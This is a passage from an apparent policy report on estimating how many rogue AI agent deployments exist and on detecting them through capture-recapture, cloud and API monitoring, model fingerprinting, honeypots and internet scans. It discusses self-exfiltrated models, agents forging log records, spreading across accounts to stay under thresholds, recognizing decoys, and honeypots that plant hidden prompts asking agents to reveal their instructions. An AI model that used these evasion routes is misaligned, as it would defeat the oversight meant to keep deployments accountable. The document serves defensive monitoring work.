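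Poor matching can make these estimates much less reliable. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) treated three incomplete logs of an agent's actions as three lists and estimated how many actions were missing from all of them, in an experiment where the true number was known. In one test environment, the 95% intervals contained the true number 94.6% of the time when records had exact identifiers. This fell to 40.1% when software matched records by what each action had done, because different actions often had the same effect.

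Identifiers that agents write themselves are also unreliable. In the same study, forging 5% of the records in all three logs reduced the success rate to zero. Agents on the German wiki chose their own names, so a shared name is weaker evidence of a match than a server address the agent could not alter.

### Lists that depend on each other

If being on one list makes a site more likely to be on another, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The September 2026 searches had this problem because many used names and phrases from the same wiki data. Suppose agents used 60 sites, but only 20 contained those names. Two teams that search for the names find 12 and 10 of the 20 sites, with about 6 in common. Chapman's formula gives 19, which is close to the 20 sites that contain the names but less than a third of the 60 that agents used.

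Skipping sites that are already known has the opposite effect. If a team finds 10 sites but omits three of the four that another team has published, it will list 7 sites with one match, and the estimate will rise from 28 to 51. People who hunt for rogue agents have good reason to skip known sites, since a new site is more useful to the public than another report of an old one. But a list of only new sites can't be used for capture-recapture.

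Both kinds of dependence probably affect the 2026 lists. Andrew Yoon of CivAI counted only previously undisclosed sites, so his list seems to leave out known ones. Axios reported that the researchers who documented the wiki added 10 sites to their report after volunteers set up a shared chat server. Any of those sites that came from the volunteers would not be independent finds. The two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

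Theodoro also tested dependence in a live system where both of an agent's activity logs lost records during the same outages. The range estimated from these two logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were too low by about 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the state the agent left the system in. The model allowed the two activity logs to depend on each other, like teams A and B above, but assumed that the end state was independent of both. With this addition, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 runs.

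The experiment used one test system with logs designed to fail together, and Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs because of technical faults. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that one list of a different kind may be more useful than several similar ones. A cloud company's billing records could be that different list, used alongside lists from web searchers.

When the amount of dependence is unknown, analysts can show how much it would change the estimate. For two lists, the number of unseen sites is (only on list 1) × (only on list 2)/(on both), multiplied by the odds ratio between the lists. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and a higher one means they tend to include the same sites. In the example of lists with 12 and 10 sites, 8 are only on the first, 6 are only on the second and 4 are on both, which gives 12 unseen sites if the odds ratio is 1, 24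 if it is 2 and 6 if it is 0.5. Adding the 18 listed sites, an authority could publish a range of 24 to 42 sites in total and state that it assumes an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2.

### Sites that are easier to find

Even teams that never communicate will produce overlapping lists if the same sites are easy for everyone to find. In an invented population of 100 sites, 20 are conspicuous, and each of two teams has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other 80 are obscure, and the chance is 5%. Each team finds about 20 sites, and about 13 sites appear on both lists, so together the teams have found 27. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 31. The teams would reasonably conclude that they had found nearly every site, but they would have missed 73.

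AI incident databases are likely to share this bias. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass. First, someone must detect the harm and recognize it as an AI failure, and at the end a database must pick up the report. Dramatic incidents with English-speaking, well-resourced victims are more likely to pass, and the biases multiply from one filter to the next. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, notes that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Two such databases would overlap heavily on incidents involving OpenAI or Alphabet, which would make both look more complete than they are.

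Analysts can reduce the bias by dividing the population into groups whose members are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each. If we could tell the conspicuous sites from the obscure ones, the expected numbers would give the correct totals of 20 conspicuous and 80 obscure sites. But both teams would find the same obscure site only 0.2 times on average, so they would usually have no obscure sites in common and no usable estimate for that group.

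### Different populations that produce the same data

Analysts can use a model in which some sites are easier to find than others, but they then need to assume something about how the chances of detection vary. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of this kind can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes. Without such an assumption, population size is non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not determine it.

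*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) includes a worked example in which researchers try five times to catch the animals in a population. Two standard curves, the logit-normal and the beta, describe how the chance of capture might vary between animals. The table shows what each predicts for every 100 animals caught at least once.

| Assumed curve | Caught once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never caught |
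|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

Researchers can observe everything except the last column. The differences in the other columns are so tiny that only a huge sample would reveal them, but the number never caught is nearly twice as high under the beta curve. In another of Link's examples, with six attempts, the observable data are identical whether the number never caught is 15 or 22 per 100 caught, so no sample size would help. Every animal in that example had at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, so the problem isn't limited to animals that are almost impossible to catch.

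Other statisticians have studied what the data can still establish. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives a general test for whether a chosen family of models has a unique answer. This helps only if there is a good reason to choose that family, and for rogue agents there currently isn't one. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one estimation method estimates the highest lower bound that the data can support. A lower bound may well be the most that an authority can defend, but it can be far below the truth. For the data in the table, Chao's formula gives only about 25 unseen animals per 100 caught.

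In Theodoro's simulations, such an error was easy to miss. When logs were 20% more likely to lose the actions that were invisible in the end state, the share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%. The intervals were barely wider than before, and nothing else in the results indicated a problem.

Capture-recapture estimates leave out members of the population that no list could include. Zander and colleagues give the example of a printer behind a firewall that neither starts outside connections nor answers them. The method would also miss AI models that run entirely on their operators' own hardware, and agents that avoided every source. If 50 deployments were detectable and 500 were not, even perfect data would give an estimate of 50. More lists of the same kind wouldn't change this, so a published estimate should state which deployments its sources could have detected.

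### Counting internet addresses

The most encouraging precedent is an estimate of how many IPv4 addresses are in use. An IPv4 address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet, and there are about 4.3 billion of them. For *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture* (2013), Zander, Andrew and colleagues sent signals to every allocated address over several rounds and received replies from about 525 million. They added six other sources, including Wikipedia's edit records, a list of suspected spammers and the logs of an online gaming service, which brought the total seen to 714 million. Using log-linear models, they estimated that 950 million to 1.09 billion addresses were in use.

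They tested the method by hiding the addresses that appeared in only one source and predicting their number from the other sources. The two-list formula's range contained the true number for only one of the seven sources and was too low for the other six. The log-linear models were right for five and nearly right for a sixth.

Later evidence also supports the method. By the end of 2014, Zander and colleagues estimated that 1.2 billion addresses were in use. *New Perspectives on the Active IPv4 Address Space* (Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2016) counted 1.2 billion active addresses during 2015 in the records of a company that delivers web content around the world. The comparison is not exact, because the records miss many servers and routers and the set of active addresses changes during a year. But it shows that hundreds of millions of addresses missing from the 2013 count probably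 existed.

Conditions for counting addresses were unusually good because the researchers had hundreds of millions of exactly matching records from very different sources, and most users of the addresses were not trying to hide. People searching for rogue agents have a few dozen websites, most of them found in similar ways.

### Counting botnets

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from a common operator, resemble rogue deployments more closely than ordinary internet addresses do. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) infiltrated botnets and counted their members directly. They ran into problems that would undermine capture-recapture, although they did not use that method.

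*One Botnet to Rule Them All*, a section of a 2007 paper, reports 1,153,371 bots counted by user name and 426,279 counted by internet address. Neither figure allows for computers that belonged to more than one botnet. The time period mattered even more. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, another section of the same paper, reports that some botnets had infected more than 100,000 computers over their lifetimes but usually had only a few thousand online at once.

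Bots could also copy themselves. *Challenges and Caveats* (2007) reports that about 130,000 bots in 20 botnets created 2,383,500 clones, or about 18 each on average. Clones on two lists would probably have different names, so analysts would fail to match them and overestimate the population. Agents can also start copies of themselves and choose new names, which is another reason to count deployments instead of agents.

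### Counting victims of slavery

The best-known use of the method on a population that other people are actively hiding is an estimate of slavery in the United Kingdom. In 2014, the government published the statistician Bernard Silverman's estimate that there had been 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in the previous year. Kevin Bales, Olivia Hesketh and Silverman later described the method. The estimate used six lists, from local authorities, charities, police forces, other government bodies, the National Crime Agency and the public, which together named 2,744 people.

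The lists barely overlapped. After Silverman combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, 2,523 of the 2,744 people were on only one list, 214 were on two and 7 were on three or more. The estimate of more than 8,000 unknown victims therefore depended on the 221 people who were on more than one list and on how the model treated dependence between lists.

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, tested how the choice of pair terms affects the estimate. The original method, which added pair terms one at a time if they were statistically significant, gave about 11,400 victims for the six lists. The result was 12,200 with no pair terms and 14,200 with a much stricter test for adding them. Silverman considered these differences undramatic but found that a small proportion of possible models gave rather different answers.

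Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, were much more critical. They refitted the five-list version with all ten pair terms instead of the six that the original method selected. The estimate hardly changed, from 11,313 to 11,233, but the 95% interval widened from 9,889–13,063 to 6,155–20,761. They argue that the original interval was too narrow because it ignored the uncertainty in choosing the terms. They also point to two estimates for the Netherlands in 2014, 17,812 and 7,840, whose intervals do not overlap. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for counting victims of slavery.

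Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows the true number of victims. But the criticism of the narrow interval seems sound, and it would apply even more to rogue agents, for which there are far fewer records. Whitehead and colleagues also note that several agencies might detect careless traffickers while none detects competent ones, a bias that probably affects lists of AI agents too.

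### What searchers would need to record

No published work seems to use capture-recapture to count unauthorized AI deployments or AI incidents. Theodoro's study is the nearest, but it counts the missing actions of known agents. It also mentions attempts to use the method for other AI tasks, including one that estimated labeling errors from the verdicts of several AI judges. That attempt produced valid intervals, but they were too wide to improve on a simple count.

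An estimate requires the overlap between the lists as well as the totals published in September 2026. Chapman's formula would give a total of 34 sites if Yoon's list of 18 and the wiki group's list of 23 had 12 sites in common, and 90 if they had 4. Even with the correct overlap, the estimate would be unreliable because of the shared clues and the omission of known sites.

To make future lists usable, each team would need to save its complete results, including sites that were already public, before looking at anyone else's. For each site, the team should record the exact address, the dates of agent activity, the date of discovery and the search that led there. It should also note whether it already knew about the site, so that analysts can separate independent finds from copied ones. The teams would need to agree beforehand on the period covered and what counts as one site or one deployment.

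Searchers should also record the size of each deployment. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate both the number of unreported fatal incidents and the number of people who died in them. A similar analysis could estimate how many deployments searchers had missed and how many agents those contained. It would have to allow for small deployments being harder to find, because otherwise it would assume the missed ones were as large as the known ones.

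Obtaining lists of different kinds may be harder than keeping good records, because compute providers and API hosts may be unwilling to share customers' details with competitors or the government. Zander and colleagues faced the same problem with internet addresses and developed a way for several organizations to calculate the overlap between their encrypted lists without revealing the entries to one another. It worked with 5 to 10 participants and more than a billion addresses. The participants must follow the procedure honestly and use the same identifier for the same thing. That identifier might be a payment account or server address, but a cloud company and a website owner often have none in common, so somebody would first have to link their records.

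## Monitoring at cloud providers, model APIs and decoy sites

An authority could ask some compute providers and API hosts to watch continuously for unauthorized deployments and report in the same way each week, in addition to handing over old records for comparison. Epidemiologists use the term "sentinel sites" for places that monitor a disease this way.

### Sentinel sites, censuses and random samples

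A sentinel site is a place that an authority chooses to watch closely, either to represent a wider population or to give early warning. For influenza, the CDC uses a network of clinics and doctors' offices across the United States. Each week they report how many patients they saw and how many had a fever with a cough or sore throat. Most people with influenza never visit one of these clinics, but if the share of patients with these symptoms rises at many of them at once, influenza is probably spreading.

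A census tests everybody, and a random sample tests people selected by chance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's Office for National Statistics tested people in randomly chosen households, whether or not they felt ill. Statisticians knew each household's chance of selection, so they could estimate how many people in the country were infected and how large the error might be. The influenza clinics volunteered and their patients chose to come in, so nobody knows how likely any person was to be counted. Their data therefore show trends much better than totals.

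Wastewater testing doesn't depend on anyone seeking care. A sample from one treatment plant can carry traces from millions of people. In 2022, British health authorities repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis. The authorities tested sewage from more parts of the city to learn where the virus was spreading, and offered children extra vaccine doses. But a sewage sample can't show how many people are infected, because some people shed far more virus than others.

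AI monitoring could copy both influenza clinics and wastewater testing. A compute provider could report how many accounts it has and how many look suspicious, much as a clinic reports its total patients and how many have flu symptoms. Measuring the total traffic between a data center and the companies that host models would resemble wastewater testing, since it would include customers nobody had complained about but wouldn't identify them. Urlquery.net unintentionally served as a sentinel site because it kept the scans that agents requested.

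### Building a sentinel network for AI

An authority would first choose which sites to monitor. These should include AI developers' internal systems, because every confirmed operator in the 2026 cases was an AI developer. They should also include kinds of site that have not yet produced a case, because a network based only on past cases would miss whatever earlier detection missed.

| Site | What it can record | What it misses |
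|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal and test systems | Agents' actions, reasoning and network connections | Deployments that run elsewhere |
| Large compute providers | Bills, processor use and data transfers | Small providers and private hardware |
| A random sample of small compute providers | Mostly the same, in less detail | Private hardware |
| Model APIs | Requests, keys and accounts | Models that run on other people's machines |
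| Public wikis, archives and scanning services | Posts, usernames and requests | Agents that leave nothing in public |
| Decoys | Everything an agent does on the decoy | Agents that never visit or that recognize it |

All sites of one kind should then report the same signals, which the authority sets out in advance. For example, a compute provider might report every account that shows at least two of three signals: a disputed payment, a sudden jump in processor use, and a customer who doesn't answer messages. If the authority later changes the signals, the sites should report under both sets of rules for a few months, so that a rise in reports caused by the new rules isn't mistaken for an outbreak.

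Some sites will have too many accounts to examine all of them. Suppose a provider thoroughly examines a random 10% of its accounts each week. The authority can estimate how many unauthorized deployments were running in a given week by multiplying the number found by ten. The chance of examining a particular deployment at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>*w*</sup>, where *w* is the number of weeks it runs. That is 10% for a deployment that lasts one week, 34% for four weeks and 72% for twelve. A higher sampling rate is therefore most useful for finding brief deployments.

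The authority also needs a threshold for investigating. For influenza, the CDC sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average share of patients with symptoms in weeks when little influenza is circulating. In a hypothetical AI example, if a provider flags an average of 40 in every 100,000 accounts each week, with a standard deviation of 5, the authority would start a wider investigation when the number passed 50. This method would suit common problems such as stolen API keys. For self-exfiltrated models, one probable case should be enough, just as one finding of poliovirus is enough for health authorities to act. A threshold also can't be so low that it produces more false alarms than investigators can handle.

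When a site crosses the threshold, investigators have to save the logs, ask the account holder whether they approved the activity, and look for connected accounts at other sites. OpenAI's experience in June showed that tracing the source is not enough. Investigators should also examine a few randomly chosen accounts that showed no signals, because that is the only way to learn what the signals miss.

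### Identity checks on cloud customers

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify their largest customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Providers would check anyone using more than a set amount of computing power and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with training very capable models and with loopholes in export controls, so they wanted a threshold high enough to exempt most customers.

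The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not seem to have finalized the rule, so its requirements have probably never taken effect.

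The rule would have been a poor tool for counting rogue deployments anyway. It did not cover American customers, and a threshold meant for training is far too high to catch somebody who only runs a model. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, or weight, that the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and an agent generates 5 million tokens a day, the agent needs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a day. The revoked order set its main reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a thousand such agents would take about 270 years to reach. Agents also process the text they read, but even if that multiplied the work by ten, they would need about 27 years.

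Identity checks could still help if they applied to smaller customers. They would give investigators someone to ask and could reveal that several accounts belong to one person. But they wouldn't expose a thief who uses a stolen account, because the verified identity would be the victim's.

### Usage records and split jobs

Compute providers can learn a fair amount about a job without reading the customer's code or data. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), they can observe the hardware a customer orders and for how long, the energy the job uses, and the data that moves between machines or in and out of the data center. Some providers also record how hard each processor is working.

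A copied model would affect several of these records. Somebody has to transfer its weights to the rented machines, and a trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes. The processors' memory then stays nearly full while requests come in and answers go out. Any business that lawfully runs a large open-weight model produces the same pattern, so a provider would need another reason for suspicion, such as a customer who cannot explain the bill.

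An agent's running costs can also fall over time. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent dealing with a real bureaucratic process reorganized its own work partway through, without being asked, and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. A spending threshold that would have caught the agent on the first day might have missed it later.

Seferis and Fist studied "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a large training run into smaller jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. Money launderers split large payments for the same reason. Their proposed method first compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and data transfer speed between machines. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training. They suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10<sup>24</sup>,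 a hundredth of the revoked legal reporting threshold, so that the method catches parts of a run as well as whole runs.

The method then adds up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total reaches the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough, an inspector looks at the customer. For example, if a customer splits a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into 50 equal jobs, each uses 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The method flags all 50 and adds them back up to 10<sup>26</sup>. If the customer splits the run into 200 jobs, each uses only 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, but the method would probably still flag them for their speed or data transfer. A customer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but can't remove the computation that training requires.

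This is a good argument about training, although Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real jobs. The method also depends on identity checks, because it adds up jobs by customer. It would fail if parallel jobs could train almost independently, which they identify as a serious weakness. Researchers have cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 500 when training small models, but Seferis and Fist calculate that even a thousandfold cut would leave a detectable amount for a frontier model.

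That weakness applies to running a finished model, because separate copies don't need to exchange data. Twenty copies on 20 accounts would look like 20 unrelated customers. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten companies can host the training of a frontier model, whereas many more could host a running copy. Split-job detection is therefore useful for finding secret training, but an authority that wants to count copied models will need another way to link the accounts running them.

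### The case for watching model APIs

Bollinger and colleagues favor monitoring model APIs because few companies host the strongest models. They expect API monitoring to matter more as models' abilities come to depend on inference, the computation they do while answering, as well as on training. The paper cites industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that stolen weights are becoming less important than access to an API.

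An API host also sees the text of each request, which a compute provider usually does not. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against roughly 30 organizations, and believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. AI agents did 80–90% of the work, according to a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). This case shows that an API host can catch a serious operation, but we can't infer from it how many such operations hosts miss.

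The volume of legitimate traffic makes detection difficult. If an API host processed a hypothetical 10 trillion tokens a day, an agent generating 5 million would account for one token in 2 million. Many lawful programs also run all night and respond faster than a person could. Bollinger and colleagues rate such continuous activity as a low-value signal because it is easy to imitate. They rate traffic to API hosts as a high-value signal but only moderately feasible to monitor.

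Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that attackers already divide their work among several models and platforms, so no single company sees enough of it. In February 2026, researchers discovered an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that had used both OpenAI's models and Claude. Each company could have seen only its own part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose an international exchange where model hosts and cloud companies would pool their warnings.

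The most fundamental objection is that an agent doesn't need an API if it can run a model somewhere else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In early 2026, METR judged that some models had the means to start a small rogue deployment. If that gap holds, anyone should be able to download a model about as capable as these by early 2027. The operator would still need powerful hardware, but could own it or rent it from a small company. A self-exfiltrated model would not need its developer's API either.

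So the argument is strongest for agents that depend on the very best models, and those agents may well be the most dangerous. It is a much weaker basis for counting, because an unknown and probably growing share of unauthorized deployments could run on models that are a few months out of date.

### Stolen keys and clusters of accounts

Most API hosts identify a customer by a key, a string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. According to NewMaxx (2026), a technology writer, the flaw allowed strangers to read a server's memory, including any API keys stored there. A flaw like this could expose many unrelated customers' keys at once.

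An API host can look for changes in a key's usage. If a bakery's account normally handles a few hundred customer questions a day and one night starts sending long requests about other companies' networks, someone may have stolen the key, and the host can ask the bakery whether it sent the requests. The bakery would probably notice the higher bill eventually, but a large company that spends millions on AI might not notice the cost of one more agent.

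Spending thresholds are also easy to avoid, deliberately or not, by spreading agents across accounts. At the API prices Bollinger and colleagues used, a very active agent costs about $75 a day, or $2,250 in a 30-day month. If a host reviews only accounts that spend more than $5,000 a month, 30 accounts with one agent each would escape review while spending $67,500 in total. The host would have to group accounts that share a feature such as a payment card, an internet address or a distinctive set of instructions, and apply the threshold to each group's total spending.

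Grouping accounts by what they share can put unrelated users together, because everyone in a university may share an IP address and thousands of lawful customers may use the same published instructions. It can also miss real links, because two accounts run by the same person may have nothing visible in common. Each group therefore counts only as a possible deployment.

### Identifying which model is answering

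Identifying the model behind a suspicious service can help investigators decide what kind of case they have. If a small hosting company offers a model that responds exactly like one its developer has never released, somebody may have stolen the weights. If the service runs a common open-weight model, there may be nothing to investigate.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers can train a model to give its name and version when asked. Developers can also embed a pattern, called a watermark, in an open-weight model's weights. Researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model is a modified version of another. Bengio and colleagues warn that very broad tracking could turn into surveillance of legitimate research and private use.

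Questions work only if investigators can talk to the model directly. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind a hacking agent using only what the agent did on the defender's server. They built fake services that offer something an agent would want, such as access keys. To get the keys, the agent has to name its model and write a short text, such as a record explaining a change to the system. Some of the services also delay a response to measure how long the agent's software will wait.

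Models describe the same change with different wording and organization, which is enough to tell many of them apart. A method based on these differences identified the correct model about 90% of the time across 15 models. In a separate test with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, it identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues also told six models to give a false name. This made the names useless for identification, but the writing still helped.

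Those results are impressive for such limited information, but they come from tests in which the correct answer was always among the candidates. When the method relies on writing style, it picks the known model with the most similar writing, so it would misidentify an unreleased model like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A developer could add samples from its own unreleased models, but outsiders can't. An authority should treat the result as one piece of evidence about a case, not as confirmation of who operated the AI.

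### Decoy servers

Security researchers call a decoy like this a honeypot. It has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is worth investigating. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems, has run the longest public experiment with decoys for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes servers that seem easy to break into, with ten internet addresses in several countries. The researchers named some of the servers to sound like government or defense systems, and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

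The servers hide messages to AI models in the text that a visitor sees after connecting. Each message contains an instruction to take some odd extra step, such as typing a particular command. Ordinary attack software ignores the message because it cannot understand it, but an AI agent may follow it. If the visitor follows it, the server prompts the visitor to reveal its original instructions, and the researchers check how fast it responds. In their own tests, AI agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, too fast for a person to read the message and type a reply.

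In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* website showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 potential agents, 3 of which were confirmed because they also passed the timing test. For early 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues report more than 21 million attempts and the same 14 potential and 3 confirmed agents.

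Even the count of 14 agents may be too high. The website's list of origins shows that these were 14 attempts from seven internet addresses, two of which are nearly identical, so there may have been six operators or fewer. Some of the visitors may also have been people. Reworr and Volkov describe one that obeyed the hidden message but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they thought it was probably human.

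But the decoys probably miss many agents. Between December and early 2026 they recorded over 4 million more attempts but no new potential agents. There may have been fewer AI agents, or the agents may have become better at ignoring hidden messages. Bengio and colleagues report that such messages have been succeeding less often, though attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. Reworr and Volkov also based their 1.7-second time limit on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Models that reason for longer before acting could easily exceed that limit and be mistaken for humans.

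Agents may also recognize decoys. In an experiment that Pasquini and colleagues cite, a hacking agent identified common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Professional hackers may be no better at recognizing decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professionals who explored a network interacted with its decoys, even when researchers had warned them about the decoys. An authority could make its decoys harder to recognize by copying real systems closely, but complex decoys can cost millions of dollars.

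The location of Palisade's decoys is probably an even bigger limitation. They imitate one kind of server that hackers attack constantly, mostly with simple software. The agents discovered in September 2026 were using wikis, text-sharing sites and web archives, so these decoys had little chance of detecting them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest putting decoys near things that a self-sustaining agent would need, such as processors, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency. A developer could also leave files that look like model weights on its own network and set an alarm to go off if anything reads or moves them. An authority could add a decoy wiki that looks neglected and that anyone can edit.

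Other decoys measure the demand for stolen computing power. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four fake Ollama servers, two in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In the 84 days to 20 September 2026, they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 interactions per server per day. The security firm Sekoia ran a decoy of another AI program and caught an attacker who stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its agent. Visitors to these decoys may be people, ordinary software or AI agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to tell whether a person controls an agent.

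### Scanning the internet for model servers

Besides setting up decoys, researchers can scan the internet for exposed servers. A scanner can try every public IPv4 address, and a server that accepts connections from the internet will usually respond. For *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security companies SentinelLABS and Censys spent 293 days scanning for computers that ran Ollama and could be reached from the public internet. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting, so many owners had probably exposed their servers without understanding the consequences.

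In Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate*, one of the researchers calls this "a global census". The term fits only loosely, because the scans tried to reach every exposed Ollama server but did not cover servers running other software or any behind a firewall. For that reason, the researcher also describes the total as a floor. NewMaxx reports that Cyera later put the number of exposed servers at roughly 300,000. The difference might reflect growth, a different method, or both.

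The total also includes both brief and lasting servers. About 36%, or 63,000, appeared in only one observation, while 13% produced nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the researchers may have counted some computers several times. They recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If they checked each server about once a day, the prevalence, or number of servers reachable at a time, was only about 25,000, a seventh of the published total.

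Most of these servers are probably lawful, since their owners were running open-weight models on their own or rented machines. Nearly half could use tools as well as produce text, which is normal for modern software. The researchers found instructions for writing malicious programs or attacking computers on 1,385 servers, less than 1% of the total, and some of those seemed to belong to legitimate security researchers. Scanning can't determine whether anyone gave permission for a model to run.

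The exposed servers do matter in another way, because a stranger can use them without paying. An agent could send its requests to one of them and leave no trace at a commercial API. The scans therefore list places where stolen access could occur. Investigators could warn the owners and ask some of them to keep logs, which would turn a few of the servers into sentinel sites. This would not always work, since SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

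The scan also gives some idea of how much a monitoring network limited to big companies would miss. Large cloud companies hosted only about a third of the exposed servers. Smaller independent cloud companies hosted the largest share, 32.8%, of the servers that were running a model. These results suggest an authority shouldn't assume small providers and homes are unimportant, although exposed Ollama servers are not typical of all AI computing and many run models small enough for a gaming computer.

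### From coverage to an estimate

To estimate the total number of unauthorized deployments from cases found at sentinel sites, the authority needs to know *c*, the share of all such deployments that use the watched sites, and *s*, the share of those that the sites catch. If the sites find *n* cases, the estimated total is *n*/(*c* × *s*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the watched compute providers hold 60% of a country's AI computing capacity and catch half of the unauthorized deployments on their machines. They find 6. If 60% of all unauthorized deployments run there, the estimated total is 6/(0.6 × 0.5), or 20. But these deployments may avoid large providers, or have no way to pay them. If only 10% run there, the estimate is 6/(0.1 × 0.5), or 120.

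Both assumptions fit the same finds, so collecting more finds from the same providers would not settle which estimate is right. Chance adds further uncertainty: with only 6 finds, the 95% interval is about 7 to 44 deployments under the first assumption and about 44 to 260 under the second. An authority that published only "20, with a range of 7 to 44" would be hiding the larger uncertainty about which assumption is correct.

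The number of deployments on the watched providers' machines can be estimated without *c*. If those providers catch half of their cases, the number is about 12. The authority could publish that figure and then extend it with a random sample. Say the country also has 200 small compute providers, and the authority picks 20 at random. If those 20 find 3 cases, again catching half, the estimate for all 200 is 3/(0.1 × 0.5), or 60. Chance alone would allow anything from about 12 to 175. Together, the large and small providers would have about 72 deployments, not counting any on private hardware. Adding cases from model APIs could count some deployments twice, because one deployment can use both a rented server and an API.

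Cases found in other ways can help estimate *c*. Suppose victims report 20 unauthorized deployments, and investigators find that 4 of them ran at the large providers. This suggests that *c* is about 20%, which gives a total of 12/0.2, or 60. With so few cases, the 95% interval for *c* alone would put the total between about 27 and 210. The estimate of 60 may also be too low, because investigators can more easily trace deployments that ran at large companies with good records.

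The share of deployments at watched providers can also change once people or AI systems learn which sites are watched. Suppose the true total doubles from 20 to 40 in a year, while the share at watched providers falls from 60% to 20%. If those providers still catch half of what they host, their finds fall from 6 to 4, and the authority sees a one-third decline despite the doubling. To notice the shift, it would have to keep sampling providers outside the network and checking where cases reported by victims had run.

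## How much a monitoring system catches, how often it errs and how late it is

The estimates from sentinel sites assumed that providers catch half of the unauthorized deployments on their machines. An authority would have to measure that share. It would also want to know how many alarms are false and how long a deployment runs before anyone finds it.

### One detector and the whole system

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags among those it examines. A monitoring system's sensitivity is the share of all true cases that reach the authority. This is usually much lower than the detector's sensitivity because the system loses cases at every level of the surveillance pyramid.

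Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of deployments leave a trace and that providers collect 70% of those traces. The detector flags 90% of the collected traces, investigators recognize 60% of the real cases among the flags, and companies report 80% of the cases they recognize. The system's sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 27%, while investigators who recognized 90% of the real cases among the flags would raise it to 36%.

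Multiplying the shares works only if each one is measured among the cases that passed the previous step. If a company tests its detector on the most obvious deployments, the 90% may not apply to the traces that its providers collect.

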